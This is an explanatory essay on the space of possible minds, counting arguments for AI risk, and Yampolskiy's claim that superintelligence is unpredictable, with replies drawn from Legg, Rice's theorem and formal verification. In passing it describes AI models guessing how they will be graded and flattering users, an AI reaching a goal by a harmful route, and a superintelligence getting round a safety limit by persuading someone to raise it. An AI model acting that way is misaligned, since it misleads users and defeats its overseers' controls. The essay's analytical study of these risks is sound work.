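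Romero and colleagues got these figures by asking language models to estimate the world's success rates from those of the people who had taken each test. They checked the method by having the models estimate a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the typical error was only three or four percentage points. On TIMSS, an international school test, the estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83. The adjustment made the estimates less accurate by that measure, so the world-population figures are provisional.

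Animals are still mostly measured on separate scales. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual laboratory with 900 tasks, inspired by research on animal cognition, that both people and AI agents can attempt. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that in an earlier competition on such tasks, the best agents did much worse than a child at everything except food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity. *CheeseBench* (2026) adapts published rodent experiments for language models, which receive no task-specific instructions, only a numerical reward. The comparison with real rodents is rough because the animal baselines are approximated from earlier studies.

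### Testing a copied mind

Two different minds can have the same profile, so checking an upload requires another kind of test. Yampolskiy's test, in which an examiner questions the copy, could easily miss a small difference. If a copy would answer one question in a thousand differently, an examiner who asked a hundred random questions would miss the difference about 90% of the time. An impostor program with access to someone's diaries and messages might also do well. But a perfect copy could fail, since people don't always answer the same question the same way.

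Yampolskiy suggests that the test could also check indirectly for consciousness, by showing that the copy's subjective experiences resemble the original's. However, he writes elsewhere in the preprint that consciousness seems to have no important effect on behaviour. If so, a copy with no experiences would give the same answers and pass the test.

### Are most possible minds inhuman?

Yampolskiy's claim that most possible minds are inhuman, meaning unlike humans, depends on what "most" means for an infinite set. A countably infinite set, such as Yampolskiy's list of minds, has no uniform probability distribution. If every mind on the list had a probability of one in a trillion, the first two trillion minds would have a total probability of 2, but probabilities must add up to 1. Any other positive number leads to the same problem, and if every mind had probability zero, the total would be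 zero.

One could instead go down the list and record the proportion of inhuman minds so far. That proportion would depend on the order of the list. There are infinitely many humanlike minds and infinitely many inhuman ones, so one list could have nine inhuman minds for every humanlike one, and another list of the same minds could have the reverse.

Reasonable ways of weighting the minds also give different answers. Suppose we list versions of a human mind, each with a different favourite number, and match each one with a version of an alien mind whose program is ten bits shorter. If every extra bit halves a program's weight, as in the Legg–Hutter measure, each alien mind has 2^10 (1,024) times the weight of its human counterpart, and the alien minds together have about 99.9% of the total weight.

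We can also weight the same minds by how likely developers are to build them. If developers train on human writing and have a 90% chance of producing a member of the human family, H1 could get 45%, H2 22.5% and so on, while A1 gets 5%, A2 2.5% and so on. Under this weighting, most minds are humanlike. The numbers are invented, but they show that Yampolskiy's claim can be true under one weighting and false under another. For safety, the weighting should reflect which minds people will create.

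Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits makes the set finite, so a uniform probability does exist. If a computer ignores anything after the end of a program, this probability favours short programs in the same way as the first weighting. A program of 1,000 bits can then be followed by any bits, so it accounts for one in 2^1000 of all trillion-bit strings. A program ten bits shorter accounts for 1,024 times as many.

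Yudkowsky used the number of possible designs to warn against generalising about all minds. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices. It adds that one may still ask what most minds are like, and that if most have some undesirable property, people may be able to find an exception. The warning applies as much to the claim that every AI will be hostile as to the claim that every AI will be kind. One cannot work out how likely a hostile AI is from the number of designs alone.

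### Do developers draw minds at random?

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges argues that Yudkowsky wrongly infers the odds of disaster from the size of the space of possible minds. Gyges compares this to a creationist argument that proteins could not have evolved because working ones are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. That argument fails because it treats evolution as a single random draw, when selection keeps what works at each step and working proteins resemble one another. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. Likewise, AI developers start from human data and earlier systems, so they explore only a small and structured part of the space.

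Gyges finds the counting argument in a 2013 essay where Yudkowsky discusses a superintelligence with random goals ("a randomly generated utility function"), and in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. According to Gyges, this confidence makes sense only if one imagines something like a random draw. But someone could be just as confident because they believe training is a poor way to instil goals, a reason that doesn't depend on the size of a space of possibilities.

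Gyges adds that a simplicity weighting puts almost all the probability on simple programs, so the size of the space matters much less than it seems. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks searching it is hopeless. But it does not show that the simple minds would be humanlike, and in the example above they were alien.

In *AI is found, not designed*, Holly Elmore explains why it may not be reassuring that AI developers don't pick minds at random. Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist and supports a pause in AI development, argues that engineers design the search for a mind, not the mind itself. A neural network has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and each combination of values is a candidate mind. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the numbers in whatever direction improves performance on the data. The result is a capable system whose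 workings nobody chose in detail, and Elmore concludes that its developers do not know what it can do.

Gyges and Elmore agree that training is a guided search but disagree about how much the guidance determines what the search finds. Different rules can fit the same data. For example, a system that has learned a rule continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 and one that has learned a rule continuing it with 58 behave identically on those four numbers. Likewise, two networks could do equally well in training and pursue different goals in a new situation. Which one training tends to find depends on the method and the data, so researchers have to study trained systems to find out.

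Gyges thinks they can, because each new system resembles earlier ones and researchers can examine its internal workings. Gyges expects things to go very wrong only if researchers badly misjudge how large a step they have taken or how well they understand their existing systems. Avoiding both errors is a substantial requirement, and Elmore's essay in effect claims that developers do not meet it. Gyges does not claim that AI is inherently safe. The objection shows that a large space of possible minds does not by itself make doom nearly certain, but it does not show that the risk is small.

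### Where training places language models

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy asked what pressures shape language models. He describes animal intelligence as a single point or small cloud in a large space of minds. Evolution shaped it through survival, reproduction and social life, giving animals fear, a drive for status and a talent for reading one another. It also favoured general competence, because failure at almost any important task could mean death.

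Language models first learn to imitate human text. Developers then reward them for solving problems and favor the versions that more people use. Karpathy expects the rewards to produce models that try to guess how a task will be graded, and the selection for popularity to produce flattery. He also expects uneven abilities, since a model doesn't die when it fails at something simple. He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but adds that they remain rooted in human writing.

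Karpathy's essay is an informal sketch with no measurements, but it helps fill the gap in Yampolskiy's axis of origin. It also shows why "humanlike" needs its own axis. A dog is closer than a language model to a person in how its mind arose and what it fears, but the language model is far closer in what it can discuss.

*CogGym* (2026) measures how closely 50 language models match people's judgements in 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning. The best model accounted for 59% of the variation in human answers to text questions, while the consistency of the human answers was 93% on the same measure. For video, the figures were 43% and 92%. Larger and newer models matched people better, though this match improved much more slowly than performance on mathematics and coding. The experiments compare only judgements, so a model could match people on all of them and still have very different goals.

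## Predicting a mind smarter than oneself

Language models can come close to human judgements partly because they learn from human writing. People trying to understand a mind more capable than their own may have no comparable material to learn from. Yampolskiy made how well they could do one of intellectology's questions, and he is pessimistic. In 2014 he argued that people can never fully understand some minds. His 2019 paper *Unpredictability of AI* offers a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" a superintelligence's specific actions, even when its final goals are known.

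Yampolskiy cites his 2015 paper on possible minds when he introduces unpredictability, but the proof uses none of that paper's results about how many minds there are or how to classify them. It relies only on the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person, so it could hold even if everything he wrote about the space of minds were wrong.

### The pigeonhole argument

In his 2014 argument, Yampolskiy observes that a human mind has finitely many possible states and that some minds have far more. He then appeals to the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. An observer with a hundred possible states cannot have a different one for each state of a mind that has a thousand, so at least one of the observer's states would have to stand for ten or more of the mind's. Yampolskiy concludes that people can never fully understand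 minds with many more states than their own.

A large counter shows the flaw in this argument. Suppose an exact description of a brain's state takes 10^16 bits. The true figure is unknown, but the example works with any figure. A counter with 10^17 binary digits has vastly more states than the brain, but one rule determines everything it does: it adds one every second and returns to zero after the highest number. Anyone who knows this rule understands the counter, even though nobody could memorise its display.

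Yampolskiy could reply that fully understanding a counter requires a separate mental state for each of its states. By that standard, nobody fully understands a counter, so failing to understand a superintelligence in that sense would be little reason for alarm.

The argument works better with description lengths than with numbers of states. Infinitely many possible minds behave differently from one another, but only finitely many descriptions are short enough to fit in a brain, so some minds have no complete description that a person could hold in their head. The part that doesn't fit might be trivial, though, such as an enormous favourite number. People can also use notes, computers and colleagues, so the capacity of one brain does not limit what a field of researchers can work out.

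### Understanding as prediction

Yampolskiy also proposes that one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. This test has the advantage of being measurable. But someone with a printed tide table can predict the tides for a year without knowing that the moon affects them, and a meteorologist may understand the weather well but be unable to forecast it a month ahead.

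He uses a different criterion for mutual understanding, which is that two minds produce similar outputs when given the same inputs, such as continuing a sequence of numbers in the same way. This confuses understanding with agreement. A parent who knows that a small child will say the moon is following the car understands the child without sharing the belief.

He adds that two minds able to predict each other perfectly would have to be identical, which is false. If one program always answers "yes", another always answers "no", and each stores the other's answer, they predict each other perfectly but always answer differently. He also says that such minds would have no free will, but that follows only from his definition of free will as the degree to which others cannot predict a system's behaviour.

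Perfect mutual prediction is sometimes impossible for another reason. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other if they differ. If both could predict each other perfectly, both would win every round, which is impossible because only one player can win a round.

### Legg's theorem on predictors

Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence Yampolskiy adopts, proved a more exact result about the limits of prediction. In his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, a predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gives it unlimited time, memory and data.

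Every predictor still fails on some sequence. Making each bit the opposite of what the predictor guesses produces a sequence on which it is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so it is barely longer than the predictor. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because a similar construction limits a probabilistic predictor to being right about half the time.

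So a predictor able to learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. A much simpler predictor would fail on the sequence that reverses each of its predictions, which is one of those it is supposed to learn. Legg also shows that n bits are enough, apart from a small logarithmic term.

A simple predictor can still learn to predict some complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses zero makes at most a million mistakes, all of them in the random bits. But Legg proves that for every n there is a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor much simpler than the sequence can learn. Whether people could learn to predict a particular superintelligence therefore depends on the patterns in its behaviour, and can't be determined just from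 knowing that it is complex.

Being hard to predict also doesn't take much intelligence. The program that reverses every guess is very simple, but it would defeat even a brilliant predictor if it could run a copy of that predictor.

### The proof by contradiction

The 2019 proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
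3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument that anyone who can predict a decision could also make it works well for chess, because someone who knew every move a stronger player would make could play those moves. It works less well when the prediction depends on the smarter party's help. For example, a patient whose doctor has explained the next three stages of treatment can predict them, but couldn't have chosen them.

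The next step assumes that anyone who makes the same decisions is equally smart. Legg and Hutter's measure supports this, because agents that act identically in every environment get the same score. But the person would have to match the superintelligence's decisions in every environment, and do so in time.

A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. In principle a person could, but it would take too long. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, so someone who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its computation. A faster computer running a copy of the program could predict the moves in time, but then the person and the computer together would match Deep Blue. This is consistent with the definition of superintelligence,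 which compares the system with people who don't have a copy of it.

The proof also rules out only perfect prediction. Suppose a superintelligence would make the same choice as a human expert in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and a better choice in the other one. The expert could predict 99.9% of its decisions without being as smart as it is, though the remaining decision might be the one that matters.

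A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that if a system reliably makes better decisions than people can find for themselves, no unaided person can predict all of those decisions in time. This is close to a principle that Arbital names after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. That principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach and the predictor has no help from a machine. In noughts and crosses, for example, people already know how to play perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play any better.

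Yampolskiy suggests that a system surprises an observer roughly in proportion to how much smarter it is than the observer. Noughts and crosses is a counterexample to this too, since a player could be vastly smarter than the observer and still never surprise them.

### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

Yampolskiy also supports his claim of unpredictability with Rice's theorem and with Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for determining how programs behave, but one can still prove things about a program one has chosen. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will print it and stop.

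Much larger examples now exist. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries, and show that each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test, so the proofs predict how the programs will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

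According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs in a simplified model of one kind of computer, and the libraries may have other bugs. Claude patched some of the code and could not complete the proofs for some other programs. These results are compatible with Rice's theorem, and engineers who get no answer about a program can rewrite it until a proof is possible.

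Yampolskiy quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who study machine behaviour, as saying that we cannot fully verify that code will always behave well "unless we execute the code". But no finite run can show that a program will always behave well, though a proof can, because it can cover every step.

A superintelligence would be far harder to verify than a software library. Nobody has defined "does not harm people" as exactly as "does not crash", which a computer can check. Engineers would also need a reliable model of the world the system acts in, including its people. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove a superintelligence safe, but they do not follow from Rice's theorem.

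### Predicting the result but not the moves

Chess players' Elo ratings provide a simple way to predict results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. As the lead grows, the weaker player can be more confident about the result but is less able to say how it will come about.

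The LessWrong article *Vingean uncertainty* uses its title to mean being unsure which actions a smarter agent will take but fairly sure of their result. It illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move by the chess computer Deep Blue, you assign a probability to each legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, you might give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using your probabilities.

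You have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move that looks bad, you have probably missed something, whereas a bad-looking move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

Such predictions require knowing the agent's goal. If someone had secretly programmed Deep Blue to lose, its skill would make a defeat more likely. Chess also has fixed rules, and players rarely care how they win as long as the moves are legal. Outside chess, the route to a goal can matter as much as the goal. An AI told to reduce traffic in a city might improve the signals or make driving so unpleasant that people avoid it. Yampolskiy warns that most paths to a desirable state are undesirable and unsafe. "Most" is as hard to define for an infinite set of paths as it was for minds, but an AI could cause harm by taking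 just one such path.

### How much remains predictable

Yampolskiy's paper also quotes people who think much about superintelligence is predictable. One is Nick Bostrom, who was replying to Vinge's description of an "opaque wall across the future" beyond which writers could not see. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he thought people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour.

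He also suggested predicting the future from the values of whoever creates the superintelligence. Each plausible set of values would have an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what those values favour. Yampolskiy uses the same word in his plans for intellectology but leaves it undefined. The prediction works only if the creators succeed in giving the system their values, and many safety researchers doubt that they would.

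The physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. He proposed starting with what the laws of physics rule out. For example, if current physics is right, a superintelligence will not send a message faster than light. Physical limits would still leave open an enormous range of harmful things it could do.

These replies weaken Vinge's wall more than Yampolskiy's position. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to foresee specific actions precisely and consistently, and he accepts that people may do better than chance. At the end of the paper, he himself predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will share one drive, to become as intelligent as possible. That seems too strong, because an agent whose only goal was to switch itself off within the next second would have little use for more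 intelligence.

### Learning from stronger systems

People who cannot predict a decision may still understand it afterwards. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital on a worse possibility, called strong cognitive uncontainability, in which an agent can win by using facts people don't know, with strategies they would not recognise beforehand as successful. One argument for taking it seriously is that people in the 10th century could not have contained the 20th century, although people in both had human brains.

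Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether chess grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts, then kept the concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples.

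Four grandmasters first tried puzzles based on these concepts without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

These percentages are based on small numbers. Each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles over the three phases, and the smallest improvement is equivalent to one extra correct answer out of 16. The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the gains. Schut and colleagues had also selected concepts that another AI could learn, so the study suggests that humans can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge but does not show how much.

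Some evidence suggests that the rest may be harder. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside another chess model of grandmaster strength. They detected these with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's strength. Familiar chess concepts are therefore a poor guide to the deeper layers, though people may still be able to learn what those layers encode.

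Sometimes people can check a result without understanding every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the result was no surprise. But Tianyi Peng, the researcher who set the task to see whether Claude could make any progress, did not expect it to get so far. The proof runs to 13 million lines, which would take about five months to read at one line a second without a break.

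People can know that a formal proof is correct without reading every step. As the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, however it was produced. People need to trust the checker and make sure that the statement it checks is the one they meant, but they don't need to predict the steps or be as capable as whoever wrote them. This works for Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians can state it exactly. Yampolskiy notes that people may know a real-world goal only vaguely, as with "make the world better", and no proof checker can tell whether a plan achieves that.

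### Can AI be completely safe?

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". He adds that people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design. His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, extends the argument from prediction to control, though he still thinks safety work can reduce the danger.

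The conclusion about complete safety depends on the further premise that a system is safe only if people can predict each of its actions, which is not true in general. A bank can stop an employee from transferring more than £1,000 without predicting any of the transfers, and the proofs about software libraries rule out crashes without anyone predicting the inputs. To make a system safe, people need to know that it will never do certain things, which can be much easier than knowing what it will do.

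A superintelligence might find a way around the limit that the bank had not thought of, perhaps by persuading someone to raise it. This is the best reason to take Yampolskiy's conclusion seriously. Designers would have to rule out such routes too. His proof does not show that this is impossible, but it does mean that they could not do it by trying to foresee every move.
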